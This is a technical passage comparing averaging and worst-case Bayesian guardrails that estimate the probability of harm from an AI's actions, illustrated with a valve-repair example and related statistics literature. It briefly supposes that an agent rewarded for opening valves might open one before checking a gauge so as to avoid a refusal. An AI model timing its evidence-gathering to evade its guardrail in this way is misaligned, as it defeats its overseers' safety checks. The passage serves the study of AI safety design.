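If α is smaller than δ times the prior of the true hypothesis, then with probability at least 1 − δ the plausible set contains the true hypothesis at every moment. Whenever it does, the highest harm probability in the set is at least as high as the true one. In the valve example, all four hypotheses have the same prior, so the threshold of 0.01 is below the limit of 0.0125 whichever one is true.

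The repair has failed at 25,000 of the 100,000 plants. An α of 0.01 is 4 percent of the prior of 0.25, so by Ville's inequality h₄ drops out of the plausible set at some point at no more than about 1,000 of those plants, on average. At the other 24,000 or so, the estimate for opening the repaired valve never falls below 0.90, and the guardrail keeps the valve shut. An averaging guardrail with the same tolerance keeps it shut only if h₄ has a weight of roughly 0.05 or more. By the same inequality, the weight could fall below that at up to about 5,000 of the plants.

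The average is calibrated over all 100,000 plants together, in the proportions that the prior assigns, whereas the worst-case guarantee holds separately for the plants under each hypothesis.

The guarantee also covers all times and all actions at once, so an agent that proposes a million actions in search of one whose risk is underestimated still has at most a δ chance of finding one. As long as the true hypothesis stays in the set, the estimate for every proposal is at least the true probability of harm. The probability that the true hypothesis ever drops out is at most δ.

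No general proof can give a better limit under these assumptions. Bengio and colleagues show this with two hypotheses that differ only about the first observation, which is certain to be a 1 under the rival hypothesis and has probability δ of being a 1 under the true one. If δ = 0.05 and the true hypothesis has a prior of 0.01, then in 5 percent of cases the first observation is a 1 and the weight of the true hypothesis drops to 0.000505, just above the limit of 0.0005. It stays there because the two hypotheses agree about all later observations.

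The condition on α is awkward in practice because it depends on the prior of a hypothesis that nobody can identify. With four hypotheses a threshold of 0.01 is enough, but with millions it must be tiny. The guarantee makes an estimate below the true harm probability unlikely, but it does not limit how far the estimate can exceed that probability. At a plant where the repair is sound, an estimate of 0.90 satisfies the guarantee as well as 0.001 does.

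### When the observations are independent

Finding the plausible set requires ranking the hypotheses by weight, which Bengio and colleagues consider much harder to approximate than the posterior itself. They therefore also look at a quantity that needs no ranking, the product of a hypothesis's posterior weight and its harm probability, which the 2024 essay had used. This product also gives a bound for dependent data. With probability at least 1 − δ, the true harm probability is at most the largest such product divided by δ times the prior of the true hypothesis. For the repaired valve, the bound is 0.027 ÷ 0.0125 = 2.16, which is useless because no probability exceeds 1.

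The product does better when the observations are independent draws from a fixed source. In the variant for such data, the estimate is the harm probability of the hypothesis with the largest product.

| Hypothesis | Weight × harm probability, action A | Weight × harm probability, action B |
|---|---|---|
| h₁ | 0.0006 | 0.0240 |
| h₂ | 0.0005 | 0.0100 |
| h₃ | 0.0006 | 0.0048 |
| h₄ | 0.0270 | 0.0012 |

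For action A, h₄ has the largest product, and the estimate is 0.90. For action B, h₁ has the largest product, and the estimate is 0.04. Both estimates agree with the worst-case rule, and neither requires choosing an α.

The guarantee for this variant rests on a theorem by J. L. Doob. If the observations are independent, the hypotheses all make different predictions, and the true hypothesis has a prior above zero, then its weight approaches one as data accumulate and eventually stays larger than any other weight. After that, a different hypothesis can have the largest product of weight and harm probability only if its harm probability is higher than the true one, so the estimate is at least the true probability of harm.

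The theorem does not establish when that point comes, and before it the estimate can be badly wrong. If h₄ were true but a run of normal readings had cut its weight to 0.0005, its product would be 0.00045, and the largest product would come from one of the hypotheses on which the repair is sound. The estimate would then be 0.005 or less, when the true probability of harm is 0.90.

The length of the wait depends on how different the hypotheses are. Suppose that each further reading is abnormal with probability 0.2 if the repair has failed and 0.1 if h₁ is true. If the repair has failed, each reading shifts the logarithm of the ratio between the hypotheses' weights towards h₄ by about 0.044 on average. In the valve example h₁ is 20 times as probable as h₄, and the logarithm of 20 is about 3.0, so h₄ would need about 67 more readings to become as probable as h₁. If two hypotheses predict the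 same observations, as with harm that occurs and harm on the record, no number of readings can distinguish them, and the theorem does not apply.

The variant is valid once the true hypothesis has nearly all the weight, but it is least useful then because the average is also close to the true harm probability. The two rules differ most while the data are still ambiguous, and during that period only the guarantee with a plausibility threshold gives a stated probability of failure. Bengio and colleagues call the assumption of independence unrealistic. They still included the variant in their bandit simulation, where the observations depend on earlier choices, and it was about as conservative as the worst-case rule with a low α.

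### The pessimistic agent

The idea and the central step of the proof predate the guardrail. Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, describe an agent that chooses its own actions to collect reward. Earlier researchers had designed agents that maximize the worst possible return, and Cohen and Hutter cite a 2003 experiment in which such extreme pessimism did more harm than good. Their agent considers only the most probable hypotheses about the world, taking them in order of posterior weight until they cover a fixed share β of the total, such as 95 percent. It then follows the plan whose expected reward is highest under the least favourable of these hypotheses.

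An agent like this would never try anything new, so Cohen and Hutter give it a mentor, who may be a human or a policy already known to be safe. At each step the agent decides whether to let the mentor choose. It draws one hypothesis about the world and one about the mentor from its posterior, and calculates how much reward the mentor's behavior would earn if both were true. It defers to the mentor if this reward exceeds its own worst-case value by more than a random margin, or if that worst-case value is zero.

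The first main result is that, in the long run, the agent's own plan earns at least as much as the mentor's would, and the probability that it defers goes to zero. Pessimism does not turn the agent into a copy of the mentor. In one of Cohen and Hutter's examples, the mentor flips a fair coin to choose between heads, which pays 1, and tails, which pays one half. However pessimistic the agent is, it ends up choosing heads more than half the time. The result does not limit how long this takes. Cohen and Hutter explain that no bound on the losses along the way is possible in a fully general world, because some actions are traps the agent cannot escape.

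The second result, "Probably Respecting Precedent", is about safety. For any event that has never happened, such as the release of a toxic gas, the probability that the agent ever causes it for the first time, without the mentor making that choice, goes to zero as β approaches one. The event only has to be simple enough for the agent's hypotheses to detect. The designers do not have to describe it to the agent or even have thought of it.

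The proof builds a twin of the true hypothesis. The twin is identical until the event happens, and from then on it predicts zero reward forever. As long as the event has not happened, the two fit the data equally well, so the ratio of their weights, c, never changes. If the twin is in the group that the agent considers, then causing the event has a worst-case value of zero. The agent does something else or, if every plan is worth zero, asks the mentor. The twin can drop out only if the weight of the true hypothesis falls very low, and Cohen and Hutter limit the chance of that with the inverse-weight argument that Bengio and colleagues later used. With w for the prior of the true hypothesis, the probability that the agent breaks the precedent is at most

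(1 − β) ÷ (c × w).

If w is 0.01 and c is 0.1, a β of 0.99999 keeps this probability to 1 percent, but a β of 0.95 gives no protection, because the formula then comes to 50 and a probability can't exceed 1. Cohen and Hutter suggest letting the mentor act alone at first, so that the true hypothesis has a larger weight when the agent takes over.

The theorem applies to harmless unprecedented events as well as to disasters. For example, an agent with a high enough β would leave it to the mentor to bring about a new cure for a disease. The guardrail avoids this because it evaluates actions by a specified harm, but someone has to specify that harm and supply a source of evidence about it. Bengio and colleagues suggest a mentor as a possible remedy for excessive caution, since a mentor who demonstrates safe behavior would give the system evidence against hypotheses that wrongly classify that behavior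 as dangerous.

In *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*, Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2021) applied the same caution to a system that learns by copying a person. For each possible action, the imitator takes the lowest probability that any plausible model of the person gives to it. These minimum probabilities add up to less than one when the models disagree, and the imitator uses the remainder as its probability of asking the person to choose. Bengio and colleagues adopted the paper's definition of the plausible set, but wrote β where it has α. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda advise setting α a few orders of magnitude below the prior weight of the true model, a weight that the designers have to estimate.

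Their toy example is a travel agent who recommends restaurants to three clients. The imitator starts with about half a million models of the agent's taste, and α is 10⁻¹⁴. A client quits once convinced that the recommendations no longer follow the right pattern. In the simulation, this happens when the evidence for some other pattern is more than 100 times as strong as the evidence for the right one. Each of the 20 runs had 32,768 steps, about 12,300 of which called for a recommendation. The imitator asked the travel agent for help an average of 487 times per run, and no client quit in any run.

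Cohen, Hutter and colleagues (2025) argue in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* that an advanced agent can behave badly even when its designers keep it close to a Bayesian prediction of what a trusted person would do. They propose replacing "don't do anything I wouldn't do" with "don't do anything I mightn't do".

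## Robust Bayesian analysis and rules in between

The averaging rule relies on the prior being about right, while the worst-case rule uses the prior only to decide which hypotheses to consider. Statisticians were studying intermediate rules decades before anyone proposed guardrails for AI. They started from the fact that people can rarely state a prior exactly. For example, the engineers at the plant gave each hypothesis a prior of 0.25, but had no particular reason to prefer that to 0.2 or 0.3.

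### Reporting how far the answer moves

In 1986 the statistician James Berger wrote that an answer is good only if it would be about the same under any reasonable prior and any reasonable model of the data. Lavine (1987), in *Prior Influence in Bayesian Statistics*, took up the practical problem of how to check whether an answer meets this standard. Robust Bayesian analysis grew out of this problem, and Berger defines it in *An Overview of Robust Bayesian Analysis* as the study of how sensitive Bayesian answers are to uncertain inputs.

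In a robust Bayesian analysis, the analyst writes down a set of priors, usually called Γ (gamma), instead of a single one. Bayes' rule turns each prior into a posterior, each posterior gives an answer, and the analyst reports the lowest and highest answers. Bose explains in *Bayesian robustness with shape-constrained priors and mixture priors* that the analysis is robust if this range is small. If the range is large, the conclusion depends on a choice of prior that the data have not settled, and the analyst can collect more data or think harder about the prior. For a guardrail, the range is small enough if all of it lies on the same side of the harm tolerance.

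Much then depends on which priors go into Γ. Pericchi (1998), in *Sets of Prior Probabilities and Bayesian Robustness*, lists Berger's requirements for such a set. It should be easy to specify and interpret, manageable for a computer, extendable to problems with many unknowns, and big enough to reflect the real uncertainty about the prior. Pericchi also distinguishes two ways of understanding Γ. Some statisticians include only priors that a sensible person might hold. Others care only about the highest and lowest answers the set produces, and do not mind if some of its members are absurd on their own.

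### Moving a share of the prior

One common choice of Γ allows for a limited error in the prior. The analyst starts from a base prior π₀ and lets a share ε (epsilon) of it go anywhere:

prior = (1 − ε) × π₀ + ε × φ, where φ is any distribution over the hypotheses.

Statisticians call this an ε-contamination class. In the valve example, π₀ gives 0.25 to each hypothesis. The estimate for action A is highest when φ puts the whole of the movable share on h₄, the failed repair. Under the base prior, the sum of prior × likelihood × harm probability is 0.00287 and the sum of prior × likelihood is 0.100. Since h₄ has a likelihood of 0.012 and a harm probability of 0.90, the highest estimate is

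[(1 − ε) × 0.00287 + ε × 0.012 × 0.90] ÷ [(1 − ε) × 0.100 + ε × 0.012].

With ε = 0.1 this is 0.003663 ÷ 0.0912, or about 0.040. With ε = 0.2 it is 0.004456 ÷ 0.0824, or about 0.054. The lowest estimate comes from putting the movable share on h₁, which fits the readings best and has the lowest harm probability.

| Share of the prior that may move (ε) | Lowest estimate for A | Highest estimate for A | Highest estimate compared with C = 0.05 |
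|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.029 | 0.029 | below |
| 0.1 | 0.023 | 0.040 | below |
| 0.2 | 0.018 | 0.054 | above |
| 0.5 | 0.009 | 0.122 | above |
| 1 | 0.001 | 0.90 | above |

The first row is the averaging rule, and the last row gives 0.90, the same as the worst-case rule. A guardrail that uses the highest estimate changes its decision about A at ε ≈ 0.17. The estimate for action B is 0.04 in every row because all four hypotheses agree about it.

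An ε of 0.2 is easier to judge from the prior it produces, which is 0.40 for the failed repair and 0.20 for each of the others. The engineers therefore have to ask whether a failed repair might be twice as likely, relative to each of the other hypotheses, as they assumed. An ε of one third gives the failed repair a prior of 0.5, as with the contractor whose repairs fail half the time, and the estimated probability of harm is then 0.078.

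Because the readings still count in this calculation and h₄ explains them poorly, moving a tenth of the prior to h₄ adds only about 1.3 percentage points to its posterior weight. Moving a tenth of the *posterior* to h₄ would raise the estimate to 0.9 × 0.0287 + 0.1 × 0.90 = 0.116. A designer who worries about the prior should use the first version, while the second suits a designer who also distrusts the likelihoods or the computation of the posterior. Pericchi considers errors in the model of the data typically more important than errors in the prior. The two can have the same effect, since doubling the likelihood of h₄ in the valve example changes the estimate exactly as much as doubling its prior relative to the rest.

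Berger and Berliner (1986), in *Robust Bayes and Empirical Bayes Analysis with ε-Contaminated Priors*, studied the range of posterior probabilities over this class, but they gave more space to selecting the one prior in the class that makes the observed data most probable and using it for the rest of the analysis. At the plant, this method would move the free share to h₁, and with ε = 0.1 the estimate for A would drop from 0.029 to 0.023. The selected prior may fit the data better, but here it is the least alarming one in the class, so the method offers no protection against a dangerous hypothesis that fits less well.

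### The worst case as the widest range

The worst-case rule is itself a robust Bayesian analysis with a very large set of distributions. Take the hypotheses in the plausible set and give them any weights v₁, v₂ and so on that add up to one. The average harm probability under these weights is v₁p₁ + v₂p₂ + …, which cannot exceed the largest pᵢ. Putting all the weight on the most alarming hypothesis makes the two equal. So

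the highest harm probability in the plausible set = the highest average over all possible weightings of that set.

Somebody who uses the worst-case rule can therefore still believe in averaging. They don't commit to particular weights for the remaining hypotheses, and they use the weights that give the highest probability of harm. In Pericchi's terms, the rule belongs to the second interpretation of Γ, since hardly any engineer who had seen the readings would put all the weight on a failed repair.

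Pericchi calls the set of all priors the natural candidate for representing complete ignorance, but adds that it is seldom useful. The lowest and highest posterior probabilities are usually 0 and 1. At the plant, the range for action A would be 0.001 to 0.90 whatever the pressure gauge showed, as long as every hypothesis gave the readings some probability, because one of the priors in the set puts all its weight on h₄ and no reading can change that. A plausibility threshold makes the range depend on the data again, but it uses the engineers' original prior inconsistently. It relies on that prior to exclude a hypothesis whose posterior weight is 0.009, then ignores it when a hypothesis that passes the threshold has a weight of only 0.03.

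Large sets of priors have a further weakness that the mathematicians Houman Owhadi and Clint Scovel call brittleness. Suppose somebody looks at the pressure readings and invents a fifth hypothesis, under which those exact readings were certain and the repaired valve leaks with probability 0.90. Its likelihood is 1, while the highest among the original four is 0.24. Moving 1 percent of the prior to it raises the posterior average for A from 0.029 to 0.109. With a long record, a much smaller share would have the same effect, because every ordinary hypothesis gives any particular long sequence of readings a tiny probability.

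One defence is to require that all hypotheses give the data similar probabilities, which would rule out the invented one. Owhadi and Scovel (2015), in *On the Brittleness of Bayesian Inference*, point out that a strict requirement makes the answer robust but learning impossible, because the data can no longer favour one hypothesis over another. Loosening the requirement makes learning possible again but brings back the brittleness. Another defence is a prior that favours short descriptions, such as the one Bengio suggests. A hypothesis that has to spell out a long record needs a long description, so it starts with a very small weight.

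### Choosing an action with a set of priors

To decide whether to open the valve, the engineers need a rule for acting on a range such as 0.018 to 0.054. The Γ-minimax rule finds the highest expected loss for each option under any prior in Γ, then chooses the option for which this figure is lowest. If Γ contains a single prior, the rule is ordinary expected-loss reasoning. If Γ contains every prior, it is the minimax rule of the statistician Abraham Wald, which guards against the worst possible state of the world. Economists have a closely related rule called maxmin expected utility, which Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler derived from axioms about preferences in 1989.

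Suppose a leak costs $20 million and a refusal costs $1 million. The highest expected loss from opening valve A is then $803,000 at ε = 0.1, so the rule opens the valve, and $1.08 million at ε = 0.2, so the rule refuses. This loss is the highest harm estimate times the cost of a leak, so the rule opens the valve when that estimate is below the harm tolerance C. A worst-case guardrail is therefore the Γ-minimax rule for choosing between acting and refusing, where Γ contains all weightings of the plausible set.

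*The use of Previous Experience in Reaching Statistical Decisions* (Hodges and Lehmann, 1952) proposes a compromise between the average and the worst case, known as restricted Bayes. The rule considers only procedures whose maximum loss is within a chosen amount of the lowest that any procedure can achieve. Among these, it picks the one with the lowest average loss under a prior guessed from experience.

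Hodges and Lehmann compared whole statistical procedures, but the idea also applies to a single decision at the plant. Suppose the engineers can also pay $600,000 to have a crew stand by while they open valve A, and the crew would limit the cost of a leak to a further $600,000.

| Option | Average expected cost | Expected cost under the worst hypothesis |
|---|---|---|
| Open A | $574,000 | $18 million |
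| Open A with a crew standing by | $617,000 | $1.14 million |
| Open B | $800,000 | $800,000 |
| Refuse | $1 million | $1 million |

Averaging alone picks A, and minimax picks B. If the engineers accept a worst case up to $400,000 above the lowest achievable one, the limit is $1.2 million, and restricted Bayes picks the crew. Compared with opening A unguarded, this costs $43,000 more on average but saves almost $17 million in expected cost if the repair has failed. With an allowance of zero, restricted Bayes would give the same choice as minimax, and with a very large one, the same choice as averaging.

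A system that maximizes average reward among the actions that pass a worst-case check works in nearly the same way as Hodges and Lehmann's rule. They set their limit relative to the best achievable worst case, so at least one option always passes, whereas a guardrail with a fixed tolerance can reject every option. That is a problem at a plant where operators must act to control the pressure, but it is what a designer wants if doing nothing is safe and every available action is dangerous.

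### Dropping hypotheses that explain the data poorly

The plausibility threshold also has a precedent in economics. *Learning Under Ambiguity* (Epstein and Schneider, 2007) describes a decision-maker who holds a set of priors and a set of views about how the data relate to what they are trying to learn. In the paper, a theory is one prior together with one such view for each past observation. After each observation, the decision-maker divides the probability of the data under each theory by their probability under the theory that fits them best. The decision-maker sets aside theories whose ratio falls below a cut-off and judges each option by the least favourable of the rest. A theory that has been set aside can return if later data raise its ratio enough.

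For the valve, the best likelihood is 0.24, under h₁. The ratio for the failed repair, h₄, is 0.012 ÷ 0.24 = 0.05. A cut-off of 0.1 would exclude h₄ and lower the highest harm probability for A to 0.005. A cut-off of 0.01 would keep h₄ and leave the estimate at 0.90. In simple cases, a cut-off of about 0.15 corresponds to rejecting a hypothesis at the 5 percent level in a standard statistical test.

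Because this test compares each hypothesis with the best one, adding a million dull hypotheses to the list doesn't change the ratio for h₄, whereas it would shrink h₄'s posterior weight towards zero. The drawback is that the test loses the guarantee that Bengio and colleagues get from Ville's inequality. That guarantee holds because the *average* likelihood, divided by the likelihood under the true hypothesis, does not rise in expectation. The same ratio for the *best* likelihood can rise, because with enough hypotheses on the list, one of them will fit very well by luck. The true hypothesis can then fail the comparison.

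Epstein and Schneider use an urn example to show why worst-case reasoning might make sense even after a lot of data. Each urn holds five balls, black or white. A coin toss at the start fixes the colour of one ball for good. Each round, a new administrator who knows nothing of the earlier draws chooses the other four and must include at least one of each colour. An observer who sees one draw per round can eventually learn the colour of the fixed ball. But even if it is black, the next urn may hold two to four black balls, so the chance of drawing black lies between 0.4 and 0.8, and no number of draws narrows this range. A Bayesian who treats all the urns as alike would settle on the past frequency of black and bet on it with confidence.

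More data can even widen the range for a while. After five draws, three of them black, a decision-maker with a cut-off of 0.1 puts the probability that the fixed ball is black between 0.4 and 0.8. With a cut-off of 0.001, the range is wider after twenty draws than after five, because a longer record can be interpreted in more ways. A chemical plant would face the same situation if the contractor sent a different crew to every repair. *Bayesian learning with multiple priors and non-vanishing ambiguity* presents a later model that also updates only the priors that pass a plausibility test. In that model, the range need not vanish even when the urn never changes.

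### Percentiles and the mean of the worst cases

Two other ways of summarising the harm estimates need a single posterior rather than a set of priors. One is a percentile, found by adding up the hypotheses' posterior weights, starting from the lowest harm probability. For action A, hypotheses with harm probabilities of 0.005 or less have 97 percent of the weight, and those with a harm probability of 0.90 have the remaining 3 percent. The 95th percentile is therefore 0.005 and the 99th is 0.90.

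Neither figure describes the situation well. The 95th percentile is almost six times lower than the average because a percentile does not depend on how high the probabilities above it are. If a failed repair leaked every time, the 95th percentile would still be 0.005. The estimate also jumps from 0.005 to 0.90 at the 97th percentile, so a small change in the chosen percentile or in the weight of h₄ can reverse the decision.

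The mean of the worst cases, which financial risk managers call expected shortfall, avoids the first problem and softens the second. For the worst 5 percent of the posterior weight, the calculation takes all of h₄'s 3 percent and 2 of the 12 percent that belong to h₃:

(0.03 × 0.90 + 0.02 × 0.005) ÷ 0.05 = 0.542.

Widening the tail to 10 percent gives 0.27, and widening it to the whole distribution gives the average, 0.0287. Narrowing it to 3 percent or less gives the maximum. The tail mean is also a robust Bayesian answer, because it equals the highest average over all weightings that multiply no hypothesis's posterior weight by more than a fixed factor, which is 20 for a 5 percent tail. Here the highest average comes from raising the weight of h₄ from 0.03 to 0.60 and giving the other 0.40 to h₃. A designer who found a factor of 20 excessive could choose a smaller one, but at a tolerance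 of 0.05 the tail mean blocks action A for any tail narrower than about 57 percent, that is, for any factor above about 1.8.

### Mean or percentile in earthquake engineering

Engineers have argued over this choice when designing nuclear plants and dams. They need to know how often the ground at a site will shake harder than a given amount, but seismologists disagree about where the faults are, how large an earthquake each can produce and how shaking weakens with distance. Analysts combine the competing models in a "logic tree", with a weight on each branch. Each path through the tree gives a hazard curve, the yearly probability of exceeding each level of shaking. Engineers must then base the design on one curve, either the weighted mean or a chosen percentile.

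Three opinion papers in the journal *Earthquake Spectra* set out the dispute in 2005. In *Probability and Uncertainty in Seismic Hazard Analysis*, Norman Abrahamson and Julian Bommer argued for using percentiles rather than the mean. At the very low yearly probabilities that matter for nuclear sites, a few extreme branches of a logic tree can dominate the mean despite having little weight, and push it above even high percentiles. They also doubted that the weights on the branches are probabilities, since experts may only be rating the relative merits of the models. Choosing a percentile also makes the desired level of confidence explicit.

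Robin McGuire, Allin Cornell and Gabriel Toro replied with *The Case for Using Mean Seismic Hazard*, which argues that decisions about safety depend on the overall probability of failure, and that only the mean provides it. Roger Musson's *Against Fractiles* took the same side. If an extreme branch dominates the mean, a supporter of the mean can answer that it should, because that branch accounts for most of the danger, just as h₄ supplies 94 percent of the average for the repaired valve.

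Percentiles also depend on how an analyst divides uncertainty into chance and ignorance. One analyst may describe earthquakes in a little-known region as striking at random places, and another as coming from faults in unknown positions. Their mean curves will be about the same, but the second analyst's percentiles will spread much further apart, because that analyst has classed more of the uncertainty as ignorance.

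Omitting a branch from the analysis distorts the mean as well as the percentiles. Jon Ake of the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission warns that a study may produce a biased mean if it fails to capture the scientific uncertainty in its inputs, and he recommends a structured process with peer review throughout.

In this dispute, supporters of the percentile found the mean too sensitive to extreme models. A percentile guardrail would likewise be less sensitive to them. At the 95th percentile, it would open the repaired valve at any tolerance above 0.005, while an averaging guardrail would refuse at any tolerance below 0.0287. A rule described as "95 percent confident" can therefore be less cautious than averaging.

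### The spread between pricing models

Complicated options are rarely traded, so banks that sell them have no market price to look up and must calculate one with a mathematical model. Several models can reproduce the market prices of ordinary options and still disagree about a complicated one. *Model Uncertainty and Its Impact on the Pricing of Derivative Instruments* (Cont, 2006) proposes a worst-case measure of this model risk. The measure is the difference between the highest and lowest prices for the complicated option among all the models under consideration that match the market prices of a set of benchmark options.

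Suppose that three such models price an option at $1.60, $1.90 and $2.70. The measure is the difference between the highest and lowest prices, $1.10. It is close to zero for a benchmark option, which every admitted model prices correctly, and the bank can reduce it for a complicated option by hedging with benchmarks. The requirement to match market prices serves as the plausibility threshold here, since it determines which models are included without giving them weights.

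With equal weights, the average of the three models' prices would be about $2.07. But there is no obvious way to set the weights, because all three models fit the available prices. The average also does not measure the seller's exposure, which in the worst of these cases is 63 cents for every option sold at $2.07. However, a bank that always quoted the worst-case price of $2.70 would lose its customers to one that quoted less, and a single eccentric model that happened to match the benchmarks could widen the spread without limit. The worst case therefore makes more sense as a reserve against a mistake than as a price.

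Cont's second measure replaces the strict entry test with a penalty. To find the maximum price for the complicated option, it subtracts each model's pricing error on the benchmarks from that model's price for the option. A model that prices the option at $2.90 and misses the benchmarks by $0.50 counts as $2.40, so the well-matched model at $2.70 still sets the maximum. A model with the same error that prices the option at $3.50 counts as $3.00 and sets the maximum instead. A guardrail could similarly subtract a penalty from the harm probability of hypotheses that explain the data badly, so that no hypothesis gains or loses all its influence at a single threshold.

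### When a free reading makes things worse

Critics such as the philosopher Teddy Seidenfeld object that minimax reasoning over sets of probabilities goes wrong when decisions are made in sequence. In *A Contrast Between two Decision Rules for use with (Convex) Sets*, Seidenfeld (2004) compares minimax with a rival rule and argues that a person who follows minimax may refuse free information. The worst-case rule has the same problem, as action B can illustrate.

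Valve B leaks if a seal inside it has worn out, and 4 percent of these seals have. A gauge on the valve shows green for one condition of the seal and red for the other, but two editions of the manual give the colours opposite meanings. Under hypothesis g₁ green means sound, and under g₂ green means worn. The engineers consider the two hypotheses equally likely. Before anyone looks at the gauge, both hypotheses give a harm probability of 0.04, so both rules allow the action at a tolerance of 0.05.

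Now the gauge shows green, which had a probability of 0.96 under g₁ and 0.04 under g₂, so their weights become 0.96 and 0.04. Under g₁ the seal is sound and the harm probability is 0. Under g₂ the seal has worn out and the harm probability is 1. The average is still 0.04, but the worst-case estimate is 1, because g₂'s weight is above the plausibility threshold of 0.01. If the gauge shows red, the two hypotheses swap roles and both estimates are the same. The guardrail therefore refuses the action after either reading, although it would allow the action if nobody checked the gauge.

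Refusing costs $1 million, while opening B costs $800,000 on average. An operator who had to follow the worst-case rule would therefore pay up to $200,000 to have the gauge covered. An averaging guardrail with an exact posterior never creates this incentive, because a free reading can't raise the expected cost if the operator can ignore it.

One way to understand the reversal is to imagine an opponent who picks the weights. Before the reading, the opponent has to choose between g₁ and g₂ without knowing the colour, and neither choice raises the estimated probability of harm above 0.04. After the reading, the opponent knows the colour and picks the hypothesis on which it means a worn seal. Epstein and Schneider avoid such reversals by making consistency over time an axiom. Their decision-maker evaluates a plan using the least favourable probabilities at each step, and so assumes the alarming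 interpretation before looking. The plan and the later decision then agree, but looking at the gauge is still unattractive.

The rival rule in Seidenfeld's paper, E-admissibility, accepts any option that has the lowest expected loss under at least one distribution in the set. After a green reading it would permit opening B, because that is the better choice if g₁ is true. It would make a poor guardrail because, in a choice between acting and refusing, an action would pass whenever the *lowest* harm estimate was below the tolerance. Opening a valve that almost everyone believed to be broken could pass if a single weighting was optimistic enough.

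Supporters of the worst-case rule can reply that a guardrail only vetoes actions. It does not decide which readings to take, and it does not have to rank plans that stretch over time. The guarantee of Bengio and colleagues also holds despite the reversal, because the estimate is at least as high as the harm probability under the true hypothesis both before and after the reading. If the colour code is g₁ and the gauge shows red, the seal has certainly worn out, and the worst-case guardrail keeps the valve shut while the averaging guardrail opens it. By comparison, the needless refusals reduce production but not safety.

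The reply holds as long as the people or systems that propose the actions have no influence over what the guardrail learns. If an agent earns its reward by opening valves and can choose when to check the gauge, it has a reason to open the valve before checking. The designers would have to take that choice away, for instance by requiring a gauge reading before any request to open a valve, and then accept the refusals that follow.

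## Does averaging hide danger, or is its tolerance too high?

Supporters of averaging reply to the charge of dilution that if an average of 0.0287 lets engineers open a valve that may be broken, then 0.05 was too high a tolerance for a toxic leak, and the engineers should lower it. Simple algebra shows how much a lower tolerance can help, because a low estimate under either rule limits how high the other can be.

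### How low the tolerance has to go

The average is a sum of products, each a posterior weight times a harm probability. No product is negative, so the average is at least as large as any one of them. For a hypothesis with a weight of at least α, this means that the average is at least α × pᵢ, and therefore

pᵢ ≤ average ÷ α.

If the posterior average probability of harm is at most αC, every hypothesis with a weight of at least α gives a probability of at most C. An averaging guardrail with a tolerance of αC therefore refuses everything that a worst-case guardrail with a tolerance of C refuses.

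In the valve example, αC is 0.01 × 0.05 = 0.0005. The averages for A and B are 57 and 80 times as high, so the stricter averaging guardrail blocks both valves. It would block A even if an inspection had proved h₁, the most favourable hypothesis, because a sound valve leaks once in a thousand openings, which is twice the limit.

The inequality assumes that every hypothesis in the set has a weight of at least α, but the ranked set that Bengio and colleagues use can also contain hypotheses with smaller weights. Suppose 10,000 hypotheses have almost equal weights of about 0.0001, and the only dangerous one, with a harm probability of 0.90, ranks among the first 100. With α = 0.01, their set contains the dangerous hypothesis, so the worst-case estimate is 0.90, while the average is 0.00009.

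A tolerance as low as αC is necessary only to catch the hardest case, a hypothesis with a weight of barely 0.01 and a harm probability just above 0.05. People usually fear more extreme hypotheses. A tolerance just under 0.009 is enough to catch every hypothesis with a weight of at least 0.01 and a harm probability of at least 0.90. At that tolerance, the averaging guardrail would still refuse A, but it would allow A once an inspection had ruled out the failed repair, since the average would then be about 0.00175.

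Lowering the tolerance therefore works well when the understood risks are tiny compared with the suspected ones, as with many catastrophes. If the ordinary risk of an experiment is near zero under all the competing theories of particle physics, a guardrail can have a very low tolerance and still allow nearly every experiment.

The 2026 averaging design by Bengio and colleagues benefits from the same effect, because it compares the risk of an answer with the background risk. If the background risk is 0.001, the margin is 2.3, and the other hypotheses leave the risk at 0.001, a hypothesis that puts the harm probability at 0.90 blocks the answer once its weight reaches about 0.01. At a weight of 0.001, it would less than double the odds of harm, and the guardrail would release the answer.

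Valve B is a problem for this remedy. Its risk is 4 percent even when the engineers know everything about it, so any tolerance low enough to stop valve A also stops B.

### What the worst-case rule leaves out

The algebra also works in the other direction. Let m be the total posterior weight of the plausible set, and suppose that every hypothesis in the set gives a harm probability of at most C. These hypotheses add at most m × C to the average. The excluded hypotheses have a total weight of 1 − m, and they add the most if harm is certain under all of them. So

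average ≤ mC + (1 − m).

All four hypotheses about the valves are plausible, so m is 1 and the limit is C. If the threshold excludes any hypotheses, the limit is higher than C. With 2 percent of the weight excluded and a tolerance of 0.05, the limit is 0.069. For the safety report with a one in a thousand chance of being flawed, the limit is about one in a thousand. The actual average was a thousand times lower, because a flaw in the report would not have made a catastrophe certain.

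Engineers who certify safety-critical software have met the same problem. In *Towards a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-based Systems*, Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues (2011) examine an informal argument they had heard from practitioners. An expert who is 99 percent confident that a program fails less than once in 100,000 demands concludes that it is safe to treat a failure rate of one in 1,000 as certain. But if the remaining 1 percent of belief could be on a program that always fails, the worst-case average probability of failure is 0.99 × 0.00001 + 0.01, or about one in 100, which is ten times worse than the expert's figure. To reach one in 1,000 this way, the expert would need about 99.91 percent confidence in one in 10,000. Bishop and colleagues call this conservatism "very unforgiving" until a long record of failure-free operation supplements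 the expert's prior beliefs.

When Sizewell B, a British nuclear reactor, was licensed in the early 1990s, the original requirement for its shutdown software was at most one failure in 10,000 demands. Industry experts could not agree that the evidence supported this, and the regulators eventually accepted one in 1,000. Bishop and colleagues use this example to ask whether being sufficiently confident in that number meant treating it as true and, if not, what happened to the remaining doubt. Anyone who sets a plausibility threshold has to answer the same question about the hypotheses below it.

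The formula uses the worst case for the excluded weight, which can be far too pessimistic. If a program survives 4,602 realistic test demands without failing, we can be 99 percent confident that its failure probability is below 0.001. Someone who knew only that confidence statement would have to allow for a failure probability of 0.011 on the next demand. With a uniform prior over the failure probability, which gives the same 99 percent, the posterior average is about 0.00022, fifty times lower. *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (2025) finds the worst posterior average over all priors that agree with whatever an assessor is willing to state. This approaches the ordinary average as the assessor states more.

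### The guarantee that averaging has

Averaging has a guarantee of its own that covers all times and all actions. It rests on the same lower limit for the weight of the true hypothesis as the worst-case guarantee, δ times the prior. Since the average is at least that weight times the true harm probability, it follows that, with probability at least 1 − δ,

true harm probability ≤ average ÷ (δ × prior of the true hypothesis).

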